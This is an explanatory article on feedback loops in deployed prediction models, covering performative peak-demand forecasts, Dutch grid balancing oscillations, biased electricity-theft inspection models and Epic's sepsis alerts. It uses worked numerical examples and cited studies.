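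A forecasting model that learns only from metered demand will attribute customers' cuts to the weather. It learns that very hot afternoons use less power than the temperature suggests, and its forecasts are right as long as customers keep cutting. But a Texas customer who believes that the August peak has already happened has no reason to cut for the rest of the month. If an equally hot day follows, the forecast will be too low by the amount customers had been cutting.

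### A forecast that cannot come true

In a made-up example, peak demand would be 80 GW if nobody responded to the forecast, and customers cut 3 GW if the published forecast is 78 GW or more. These numbers are on the scale of Texas, where ERCOT (2025) recorded an unofficial September peak of 79,918 MW.

If the operator publishes a forecast of 78 GW or more, customers reduce their use and demand is 77 GW. If the forecast is lower, they do nothing and demand is 80 GW, so no forecast comes true. The smallest possible error is 1 GW, which the operator gets by publishing 78 GW.

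If an operator sets each forecast to the last outcome, the forecasts will alternate between 80 and 77 GW forever. If it uses the average of all past outcomes instead, the forecasts will settle close to 78 GW, while demand will be 77 GW on two-thirds of such days and 80 GW on the rest. The average signed error is then about zero, although every forecast is wrong by 1 or 2 GW, so a monitor that checks only for bias would miss these errors.

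Ontario's Peak Perks programme pays households and small businesses to use less electricity at summer peaks, and a forecast peak above 22 GW can trigger it. The grid operator, IESO, activates the programme itself, at most ten times a year, so it at least knows when the response occurred, whereas customers subject to the industrial charge each decide for themselves when to cut demand.

Large customers will not all react at the same forecast. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 76 and 82 GW, each extra gigawatt in the forecast removes half a gigawatt of demand. Within that range, demand is a straight line:

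*D* = *a* − *bF*

Here *F* is the published forecast, *D* is the demand that follows, *b* is the strength of the response and *a* is a constant. In this case *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 118. A forecast comes true if *D* = *F*, which gives

*F*\* = *a*/(1 + *b*) = 118/1.5 ≈ 78.67 GW

To see whether retraining finds this forecast, suppose the operator sets each new forecast to the demand that followed the previous one, on days that are otherwise identical. Then

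new *F* − *F*\* = −*b* × (old *F* − *F*\*)

Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from *F*\* by −*b*, so the distance shrinks only if |*b*| is below 1. If *b* is exactly 1, the forecast alternates between two values, and if *b* is larger, the swings grow. A negative *b* would mean that a high forecast raises demand.

The table compares this case with one in which the same 3 GW of customers have thresholds between 77 and 79 GW, so *b* = 1.5 and *F*\* = 78.2.

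| Round | Forecast, thresholds 76–82 GW | Forecast, thresholds 77–79 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.40 | 78.40 |
| 2 | 78.80 | 77.90 |
| 3 | 78.60 | 78.65 |
| 4 | 78.70 | 77.53 |
| 5 | 78.65 | 79.21 |
| 6 | 78.68 | 77.00 |
| 7 | 78.66 | 80.00 |

In the second case, the forecast ends up alternating between 77 and 80, as it did with a single threshold. The total response is the same in both cases, which differ only in how similar the customers' rules are. Peak charges probably make those rules more similar, because in Texas everyone compares the forecast with the same number, the month's highest demand so far.

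Smaller corrections can restore convergence. If the operator moves the forecast only a fraction *w* of the way towards the last outcome, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from *F*\* by 1 − *w*(1 + *b*). With *b* = 1.5, it converges for any *w* below 0.8 and reaches *F*\* in one step when *w* = 0.4. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such loops, describes a related method that combines the results of several earlier rounds of training. But no *w* helps when all customers share one threshold, because no self-consistent forecast exists.

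### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *Q*(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

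Risk(θ) = average of loss(*z*; θ) over data *z* from *Q*(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data from *Q*(θ) gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is each model's expected loss on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. For squared error in the demand example, this second condition is |*b*| < 1.

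A stable model need not be the best one. In the straight-line example, the stable forecast *F*\* is also the best because it has no error. But if the customers' response is erratic, with a standard deviation as large as the average cut, a higher forecast brings both a larger cut and more uncertainty. The stable forecast is still 78.67 GW, with a typical (root mean square) error of 1.33 GW. A forecast of 78.4 GW has a typical error of only 1.26 GW. It is too low by 0.4 GW on average, but the customers' response is smaller and more predictable, which more than offsets the bias. Retraining would never lead to this forecast, because each round treats the latest data as given and removes the bias.

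The gap is small here, but it can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

Accuracy may also be the wrong goal for these forecasts. If the operator publishes a peak forecast of 80 GW and customers respond by cutting demand to 77 GW, the forecast is off by 3 GW, but the grid has 3 GW less to supply. Similarly, a maintenance warning can look wrong because it prevented the breakdown.

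### Fast reactions to Dutch imbalance data

In a market that updates every minute, the same kind of loop can destabilize the grid. The Dutch grid operator TenneT publishes the "balance delta", which shows how much power it is adding or removing to keep supply and demand equal, and at what price. Companies responsible for a group of power stations, batteries or customers may deliberately depart from their schedules when this helps the system and earns them money. TenneT's *Balancing markets* calls this passive balancing.

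Companies' reaction to a power shortage helps balance the grid as long as it is smaller than the shortage. If the grid is 400 MW short and companies add 900 MW within a minute, it has a surplus of 500 MW. If they then react to the surplus in the same proportion, they remove 1,125 MW and the next shortage is 625 MW. Simple price rules can cause these swings without machine learning.

In March 2025, the Dutch grid operators documented such swings in *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, Netbeheer Nederland's proposal to the regulator ACM to limit how fast units may react. Between 8:00 and 10:00 one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW. Meter data showed four large connected parties switching on and off very quickly during those hours, and the operators considered weather an unlikely cause because the parties had moved simultaneously.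 Typical swings within a quarter-hour grew from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024, and the largest swings affected the European grid's frequency.

The operators blamed fast reactions to the published data in general, not batteries alone, and expected the problem to grow as more batteries, renewables and flexible customers joined. Trade associations for energy companies and storage accepted that the swings were real but said it was unclear which parties were contributing. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) compares Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. It describes overreaction as a risk where operators rely on such incentives, and notes that companies react to imbalance prices even where the law forbids it.

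On 3 December 2024, TenneT began publishing the balance delta with a five-minute delay. It expected companies to react less to older data, although a delay can make swings worse if everyone keeps reacting as strongly. By February 2025 it reported a slight improvement, but the swings were still outside the range it could manage well. The trade associations asked whether real-time publication would let companies see when to stop reacting. TenneT agreed that it could, but feared that some companies would create imbalances on purpose to profit from them.

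The grid operators withdrew the proposed speed limit in January 2026. One reason, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), was that ACM could not see how the operators would check which units were reacting to the balance delta. A battery that switches on may be following TenneT's data, correcting its owner's imbalance or carrying out an earlier trade, and the meter reading is the same in each case.

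### What a monitor has to record

Monitoring a forecast that people react to requires a record of every version exactly as published, with the time of publication. If at 8 a.m. an operator publishes a peak forecast of 80 GW, revises it to 77 GW at 3 p.m. after seeing customers prepare to cut their use, and demand then peaks at 77 GW, a log that keeps only the last version will show a perfect forecast. The record should also include who received each version and when. Without that, an analyst can't tell a customer who responded to the forecast from one who shut down for repairs.

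The third item is an estimate of demand without the response, which no meter can measure. The usual method compares each customer's use with its use on similar days when it did not respond. Peak charges make such days scarce. If customers cut their use on all of the 15 hottest days, the comparison has to use cooler days, when air conditioning needs less power anyway, so it will tend to underestimate the response. Direct information from customers helps, and ERCOT asks utilities each year for data on their customers' ability to respond, as in its *Request for data concerning customer Demand Response capabilities* (2025).

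With this estimate, the operator can split the forecast error into two parts:

*D* − *F* = (*D*₀ − *F*₀) − (*R* − *R*′)

*D*₀ is demand without the response, *F*₀ is the forecast of *D*₀, *R* is the actual response, and *R*′ is the forecast response. If the operator forecasts *F*₀ = 81 GW and *R*′ = 4 GW, and the true figures are *D*₀ = 80 GW and *R* = 3 GW, the published forecast of 77 GW is exactly right because the two 1 GW errors cancel. On an otherwise identical day when the operator rightly expects no response, it would publish 81 GW, which would be 1 GW too high.

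### Measuring the response by withholding the signal

The most reliable way to learn how people react to a forecast is to withhold it at random. An operator could toss a coin on each of a summer's 15 hottest days to decide whether to publish the forecast. If demand without a response varies by 1.5 GW for reasons the model does not account for, one summer would measure a 3 GW response to within about 0.8 GW (one standard error). But demand would be 3 GW higher on the about seven days without a published forecast, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Customers could also buy a forecast elsewhere, which would make the experiment understate the response.

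If alerts are private, the operator can measure their effect by withholding them from only a few customers, which raises the peak less. If 1,000 customers cut 3 MW each, and each customer's use varies by 10 MW for other reasons, leaving out a random 100 raises the peak by only 0.3 GW. This measures the average cut to within about 1 MW in a day, or 0.3 MW over ten days if the days are independent. The 100 customers may miss a peak and pay for it all the next year, so the operator would have to compensate them. Peak Perks would suit this design, since IESO sends the signal itself. The customers left out would also help measure the rebound in use after each activation. IESO already includes this rebound in its forecasts.

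A public forecast reaches everyone, so the operator can't withhold it from some people to compare their demand with everyone else's. It could instead add a small random number to each forecast and measure how demand responds. With random changes of about 0.5 GW and the same 1.5 GW of unexplained variation, measuring *b* to within 0.25 would take 144 hot days. At 15 such days a year, the operator would have to make its forecasts deliberately less accurate for nearly ten summers.

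An experiment of this kind would produce an answer much sooner in the Dutch market, which has 96 settlement periods a day. TenneT's delay in December 2024 was not such an experiment, because the season and the number of fast units were changing too. TenneT could instead randomly choose a short or long delay each day and compare the swings. Short delays would risk more of the swings that had already brought complaints from abroad. With long delays, companies would probably do less to help balance the grid, and TenneT would have to activate more balancing energy. TenneT gave a similar reason for not ending publication altogether, adding that the extra reserves would tie up flexible capacity that the grid also needs to prevent shortages and relieve overloaded lines.

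## Electricity-theft models trained on the inspections they ordered

Electricity companies use the term non-technical losses for power that customers consume but never pay for, because someone has tampered with a meter or run a wire around it, or because a meter is broken or a bill is wrong. Most of it is theft. In countries such as Brazil and India it can reach 40% of all electricity distributed, according to Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*

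Many utilities now use machine learning to choose which customers to inspect for electricity theft, and they train the models on the results of earlier inspections. This creates a feedback loop, because the models' choices mainly affect which customers the utility has inspection results for. Peak forecasts also create a feedback loop, but they do so by changing what customers do.

### Choosing whom to inspect

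A bypassed meter sends low but plausible readings, much like those from a holiday flat, and usually only a technician on site can tell the two apart. Technicians are expensive, so utilities have long used simple rules to decide where to send them. Naturgy, which distributes electricity to 4 million customers in Spain, used to visit customers who had consumed nothing for months, but many of them owned empty village houses or summer apartments. *Non-Technical Losses Reduction by Improving the Inspections Accuracy in a Power Utility* reports that Endesa, another Spanish utility, had a low success rate with the same rule. Naturgy also went back to people it had caught before. This often worked, but the company learned nothing from it about new kinds of theft.

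A model replaces these rules with a score for every customer. Its inputs typically include sudden drops in consumption, consumption relative to similar customers, the tariff, the town and the results of past visits. The utility can train it only on customers its technicians have inspected, because it doesn't know whether the rest are stealing. Customers who refuse to let the technician in also go unlabeled, although they are more likely than most to be stealing.

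### Naturgy's campaigns

Coma-Puig and Carmona (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection*, describe the system that their university in Barcelona built with Naturgy over five years. For each campaign, staff choose a region, a tariff and a type of customer. The system builds a profile of each customer, trains a model on past visits and scores the current customers. Staff choose whom to visit from the highest-scoring customers, and the results go into the database for the next campaign. The company could run more than ten campaigns a month this way.

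The hit rate is the share of visits that find theft or a faulty meter. It reached 36% among customers with a contract and exceeded 50% several times among former customers whose meters were still in place. These figures come from the best campaigns, and the researchers give no average. A later data set from one Spanish region contains about 10,500 hits and almost 300,000 visits that found nothing wrong, a hit rate of about 3.4%, though it includes routine meter checks.

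The first version of the system ranked all customers together and gave high scores almost only to people without a contract, because past visits to them had found the most theft. Among those customers, it scored people in Madrid too high, because Naturgy had recorded more cases there than anywhere else. In one model for Galicia, the most important input was the customer's town and no measure of consumption was among the top ten, so the model had probably learned a good deal about where Naturgy had inspected before.

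The researchers responded by training separate models for customers with and without contracts, for different regions and tariffs, and for Madrid and the rest of Spain. This sends some technicians to groups that would never reach the top of a single national list. Separate models can't help much where a group has no recorded cases to learn from. Coma-Puig and Carmona acknowledged that the biases remained.

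Coma-Puig and Carmona next had Naturgy's staff check what each model had learned before using it. Their method, described in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (2020), shows staff how much each input adds to a customer's score, so that they can remove inputs that make no sense. In a trial, the researchers reduced the influence of one enormous theft of 260,000 kWh and dropped two inputs. One was the number of cases ever found in the customer's zone, though they kept the number found there in the past 12 months. The 200 customers with the highest scores in the test data then accounted for about 257,000 kWh of recoverable energy, up from 249,000 kWh.

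That is a gain of 3%, and the test data came from the same selective inspections as the training data. The researchers warn against fully trusting this kind of test. In 2019 they found that such tests overestimated how well campaigns would do in the field.

### Three million customers without a visit

Glauner and colleagues had data on 3.6 million customers of a Brazilian utility and the results of 820,000 inspections. Technicians had inspected 620,000 of the customers at least once and had never visited the other 3 million or so.

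To test whether the inspected customers were typical, the researchers trained a model to predict from a single attribute whether a customer had ever been inspected. If technicians had chosen addresses at random, the predictions would have been no better than chance. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions. Location scored 0.22, customer class (such as residential or industrial) 0.16 and contract status 0.04. All six attributes together scored 0.27. One proposed rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as a warning.

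A utility can run this test before its next campaign because the test doesn't require knowing who is stealing. However, it misses any selection based on facts outside the database, such as a tip from a neighbour.

Statisticians call this mismatch between the inspected customers and the whole population covariate shift. Drift appears after deployment, but covariate shift can be there on the first day. In a second study, Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, tried to correct it by giving each past inspection a weight:

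*w* = share of such customers in the population / share of such customers among the inspected

If 40% of customers live in the countryside but only 10% of inspections took place there, each rural inspection gets a weight of four. The researchers computed separate weights for location, for customer class and for the imbalance between thieves and honest customers, then combined them. They measured the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen thief higher than a randomly chosen honest customer, which would be 50% if the model were guessing. That chance rose from 60% without weights to 74% with all three.

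Glauner and colleagues combined the weights using the harmonic mean, which keeps one extreme value from dominating but corrects too little when biases compound. If a group is under-represented fourfold by location and, independently, fourfold by class, its weight should be 16, but the harmonic mean of 4 and 4 is only 4. The test also covered only inspected customers, and the researchers left an unbiased test set to future work. They wrote in 2017 that their method for measuring the bias was about to go into a commercial product, and in 2018 that their models were being deployed. They reported no field hit rate in either study, so it is unclear how much the weights helped in practice.

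### How an unvisited district comes to look honest

A hypothetical utility serves two districts. District A has 10,000 customers, of whom 10% (1,000) steal electricity. District B has 40,000 customers, of whom 5% (2,000) steal. The utility has no model yet. Its technicians are based in A, so they visit 1,000 random customers there and none in B. They find 100 thieves.

The utility then trains a model that takes as one input the number of past cases in the customer's zone. Naturgy's system used such counts for the zone, the street and the building. B's count is zero, as it would be if technicians had searched the whole district and found nothing. Within A, most people in zones with few cases turned out to be honest, so the model gives low scores to customers in such zones, including everyone in B. The next campaign visits only A. The new cases raise A's counts, and when the utility retrains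 the model, B looks even more honest by comparison.

Meanwhile, the model gets better at finding thieves in A. Suppose that the utility makes 1,000 visits a year, that thieves in A stop once caught and no new ones appear, and that the theft rate in B rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Hit rate | Thieves caught | Thieves left in A | Thieves in B | Thieves missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
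| 1 | 10% | 100 | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 15% | 150 | 750 | 2,400 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 20% | 200 | 550 | 2,800 | 3,350 |

The hit rate doubles while the number of missed thieves grows by 450. The hit rate is the number of thieves caught divided by the number of visits, so it leaves out thieves whom nobody visits. Testing the model on past inspections wouldn't reveal the problem, because none took place in B.

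A utility can also raise its hit rate by making fewer visits. If it visited only the 200 customers with the highest scores in year 3, it might find theft in 30% of visits, but it would catch 60 thieves instead of 200. Other fields also commonly check only the cases that a model has flagged, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of how to audit labels produced by AI.

### Reserving some visits for random customers

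The most direct remedy is to choose some addresses by lottery. If the utility had sent technicians to 300 random customers in B in the first year, it could have expected to find 300 × 0.05 = 15 cases. The standard error of the measured rate is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ) = √(0.05 × 0.95/300) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of visits. With 15 cases, the utility could be fairly sure that between 2.5% and 7.5% of customers in B were stealing, which means roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people. That is a wide range, but even its lower end is as many thieves as in the whole of A. Halving the width would take 1,200 visits.

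Fifteen cases are enough to show that theft is a problem in B, but far too few to train a model that predicts well who is stealing there. Rare theft is even harder to measure. If the true rate were 0.5%, 300 visits would find one or two cases on average, and about one time in five would find none.

Refusals can bias the sample if thieves refuse inspection more often than honest customers. Suppose 5 of the 15 thieves and 15 of the 285 honest customers refuse. The utility would then find 10 cases in 280 inspections, or 3.6%, when the true rate is 5%. Technicians with long lists would rather move on after a refusal, but the utility has to record each one and try the address again.

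### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

The utility now has 1,300 inspection results, 1,000 from district A and 300 from district B, and 115 of them found theft, an average of 8.8%. The true rate across both districts is 6%. The average is too high because A has a fifth of the customers but received most of the visits. More visits in the same proportions would not bring the average closer to the true rate.

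Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. Each result counts in inverse proportion to the customer's chance of selection:

estimated number of thieves = Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the visit to customer *i* found theft and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the utility would select that customer. In A, π was 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, so each thief found represents 10 thieves. In B, π was 300/40,000 = 0.0075, so each thief found represents about 133. The estimate is 100 × 10 + 15 × 133.3 = 3,000 thieves, which is correct.

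The same weights give the share of thieves that a model would miss. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting online content, uses such weights to estimate how many bad items go unreviewed. The utility would divide the weighted number of thieves among customers the model would never select by the weighted number of all thieves. If the model never selects anyone in B, it misses at least 2,000 of the 3,000 thieves, or two-thirds, however high its hit rate is.

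Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more case in B would raise the total by 133, or by 1,333 if the utility had made only 30 visits there. PinSieve caps extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but biases it. With a cap of 50, the 15 cases in B would stand for 750 thieves instead of 2,000. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of the known population size, which reduces variation but adds a little bias.

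Weighting fails entirely if π is zero. Before the random visits, for example, B had no results to weight. Weighting can also fail if π is wrong. Utilities rarely know the chance that a past inspector would pick a given house, so they have to estimate it from their data. If inspectors acted on tips, the customers they visited were more likely to be stealing than others who look identical in the database. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) gives a numerical example of this problem in which the estimated selection rate is correct on average, but the weighted result is 1.8 when the truth is 1.0. It is safest to have a computer draw the inspection list and save each customer's probability when it does.

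### Exploration rules

An exploration rule makes the lottery part of every campaign. In the simplest kind, the utility gives a fraction ε of its visits to random customers and the rest to those with the highest scores. With 1,000 visits and ε = 0.1, it makes 100 random visits, about 80 of them in B, and finds about four cases there. Every customer now has at least a 0.2% chance of selection, so no weight exceeds 500. But with only about four cases a year from these visits, the utility learns slowly about B's 40,000 customers.

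A utility that mainly wants to measure theft can send more of its random visits where they reduce the uncertainty most. The standard formula, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of visits to each district proportional to

*N* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) )

where *N* is the number of customers and *p* the theft rate. This comes to 3,000 for A and about 8,700 for B, so B should get three-quarters of the visits. The trouble is that the utility has to guess *p* first. If it takes B's empty record as a rate of zero, the formula assigns B no visits at all and the loop continues.

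*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to find wrong labels in data sets, mixes Neyman allocation with random sampling to guard against such early mistakes. Choosing 30% of the sample at random was the best setting or close to it on three data sets. On the fourth, where some labels were much rarer than others, about 70% worked best. Theft labels are also very unbalanced, which may be a reason to choose a larger share of inspections at random, but inspecting a meter costs much more than checking a label.

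Another rule is to inspect the district where the theft rate could plausibly be highest, given the evidence so far. After 1,000 visits, the rate in A could be as high as 12%. In B it could be anything, so the technicians go there first. Once they have made 100 visits and found five cases, B's upper limit is about 11% and they return to A. This rule requires few visits to B, but they stop early because it is designed to find the district with the most theft per visit. If theft in B later rises, the utility won't notice unless it lets old results expire.

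### The cost of random visits

Managers can object that random visits waste money and disturb honest customers, who would receive 285 of the 300 visits to B. If the utility could instead match the 36% hit rate of Naturgy's best campaign, 300 visits would catch 108 thieves, 93 more than the random visits would.

As the model improves, random visits miss more of the cases it would have caught, but this loss is small next to what the visits could reveal. If each thief takes 3,500 kWh a year, about what a typical Spanish household uses, the 93 missed cases account for about 0.3 GWh a year, while the 2,000 thieves in B take 7 GWh. The random visits would not recover that energy by themselves, but without them the utility would have no reason to look for it.

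Targeted visits also burden honest customers. Even at a hit rate of 36%, nearly two-thirds of visits find nothing wrong. If the model relies on past cases nearby, those visits fall repeatedly on the neighbours of people caught earlier. Naturgy's system also included local income and unemployment, on the premise that poorer areas may have more fraud. If that raises scores there, honest customers in poor areas will be inspected more often than honest customers elsewhere, whereas random selection would spread the inconvenience more evenly.

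Utilities can make random visits cheaper by combining them with work they already do. Naturgy's technicians visit some customers for general meter checks, and a utility could choose part of those addresses at random. This would also avoid suggesting to customers that they are suspects. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a way to build a representative sample that reuses as many earlier, selective audits as possible. This would save visits in A but not in B, which has no earlier audits to reuse. Naturgy already had some commercial reasons to visit customers below the top of its list. It wanted customers everywhere to see its technicians from time to time, and it was willing to consider campaigns with modest returns if they found theft in areas with no recorded cases.

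Where theft is very rare, the objection is stronger, and it makes sense to measure the grid before inspecting customers. A meter at the transformer that supplies a neighbourhood measures the electricity going in. If 100 MWh went in, customers' meters recorded 88 MWh and the wires should have lost 5 MWh, then 7 MWh are missing. *Comprehensive Data-Driven Framework for Detecting and Classifying Non-Technical Distribution Losses* (Jene-Vinuesa, Aragues-Penalba and Sumper, 2024) uses this kind of energy balance to estimate the size and duration of losses. The balance does not depend on where technicians have been before, so it could expose the theft in B.

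An energy balance shows how much electricity is missing but doesn't identify who took it. It also requires an accurate map of which customers each transformer supplies, and Glauner and colleagues note that in emerging countries, where theft is most common, the network changes quickly. Jene-Vinuesa and colleagues therefore add a model that classifies the type of fraud, but they trained it on historical cases, so it may inherit the bias of past inspections. A utility could use the balance to choose neighbourhoods with large unexplained losses, then inspect randomly chosen addresses there. It would still need a few random visits elsewhere, in case the map is wrong.

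## Hospital sepsis alerts and maintenance warnings

A utility can send a technician to check a customer its theft model didn't flag. But a hospital that treats a patient because of an alert can't find out how that patient would have fared without treatment, and a power company that replaces a suspect part can't find out whether it would have failed. US hospitals provide a well-documented case of this problem.

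### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes from a patient's record, including laboratory results and medication. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time outside researchers published a large test of it.

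Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63; guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

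At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, although it flagged 18% of all stays. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 cases it found, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how Epic defined sepsis. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A model trained to predict those onset times may learn only to detect signs that clinicians are about to intervene.

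### Predictions made before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model was doing this. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

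| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model's predictions were no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues suspect that it relied on data that reflect clinicians' judgement. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, the score rises and the doctor gets an alert about what she already suspected.

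The method probably explains some of the fall. The researchers used each patient's highest score in the period they counted. That period could last for days if a patient never developed sepsis, which gave those patients more chances of a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and counting stopped even earlier if a doctor placed an order. The performance of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Reliance on orders may therefore account for less than half of the drop. Whatever the cause, the early scores did not help to pick out patients with sepsis.

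An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its positive impact on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A model that predicts poorly could still help patients, for instance if its alerts remind busy staff to act on what they suspect. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model.

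A maintenance model can likewise reflect what engineers already suspect. If an engineer hears a turbine bearing grinding and orders an oil test, a model that counts oil tests will raise the turbine's risk score. On past data, the model will seem to have predicted the failure. To check for this, an operator can evaluate only the predictions made before the first unscheduled test or work order.

The time when an event formally begins may also be too late to be a useful target. In the survey behind *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the widely used Sepsis-3 definition. An alert 4 hours before the patient met that definition would count as early in a test, but would come about 3 hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

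### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems after staff had begun to receive its alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 visits and stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where staff did not see its scores.

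| | Four health systems | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Adjusted to each site | Standard |
| AUC per stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Precision per stay | 13–26% | 14.5% |
| AUC per prediction | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| Precision per prediction | 3–5% | 4% |

The new version beat the original at all four health systems, where the original's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84. It also seems to rely much less on what clinicians already suspect. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But they had to leave out the 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients.

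Staff still get many false alarms. At the four health systems, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops in the next 12 hours. The per-stay figures look better because they are based only on the highest score in each stay, whereas a nurse has to respond to every alert. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often muted a later, useful alert.

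The four-site results may also be inflated because the alerts could have influenced the diagnosis. A patient counts as septic under Sepsis-3 only if someone has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a doubtful case, the patient may be recorded as septic, and the alert will look correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which they took as reassuring. However, all four sites had previously used alerts from the original model, which might already have raised the earlier rate.

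### When prevention makes a good model look bad

Alerts can also make a model look worse than it is, because successful treatment prevents the events that would have confirmed the alerts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this by altering data from a real hospital model as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured AUC fell as treatment succeeded more often, although its predictions stayed the same.

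Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to decide when to repair a machine, has the same problem. Suppose a power company has 1,000 turbines and transformers, of which 100 would fail within a year if nobody intervened. Its model flags 100 machines, and 80 of these would fail. Crews repair all 100 and prevent 72 of the 80 failures. The company sees only 8 failures among the flagged machines, so a model with a precision of 80% appears to have a precision of 8%. In general,

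observed precision = *p* × (1 − *s*)

where *p* is the true precision and *s* the share of failures that repairs prevent. Here it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. If the crews improve and prevent 95% of the failures, the model will appear to get worse, at 4%. A useless model that flags 100 machines of which only 8 would fail would also score 8% if the repairs did nothing.

The model also appears to miss most failures. Another 20 machines fail among the 900 unflagged ones, so the record shows 28 failures, of which the model predicted 8, or 29%. The true share is 80 out of 100. Only the failure rate among unflagged machines, 20 in 900, stays accurate, provided that crews maintain those machines as they did before the company had the model.

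A model retrained on this record underestimates the risk of leaving machines unrepaired. Suppose high bearing temperature was the main warning sign, and the company repairs any machine with a predicted risk above 30%. In the new data, only 8% of the hot machines failed, so the retrained model flags none of them. The next year, without repairs, 80 of them fail. If the company then retrains on that year alone, the model flags hot machines again and the cycle repeats, much like the alternating peak-demand forecasts described earlier. Training on all past years together makes the lapses rarer but doesn't end them. With these numbers, the company would skip the repairs in years 2, 5 and 8.

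Adding a column for repairs does not solve the problem by itself. In this record, crews repaired the machines in the worst condition, and 8% of repaired machines failed, compared with only 2.2% of the others. A model could wrongly learn from this that repairs raise the risk of failure. Ansari and colleagues warn that the same thing happens when developers add treatment as an input to a clinical model.

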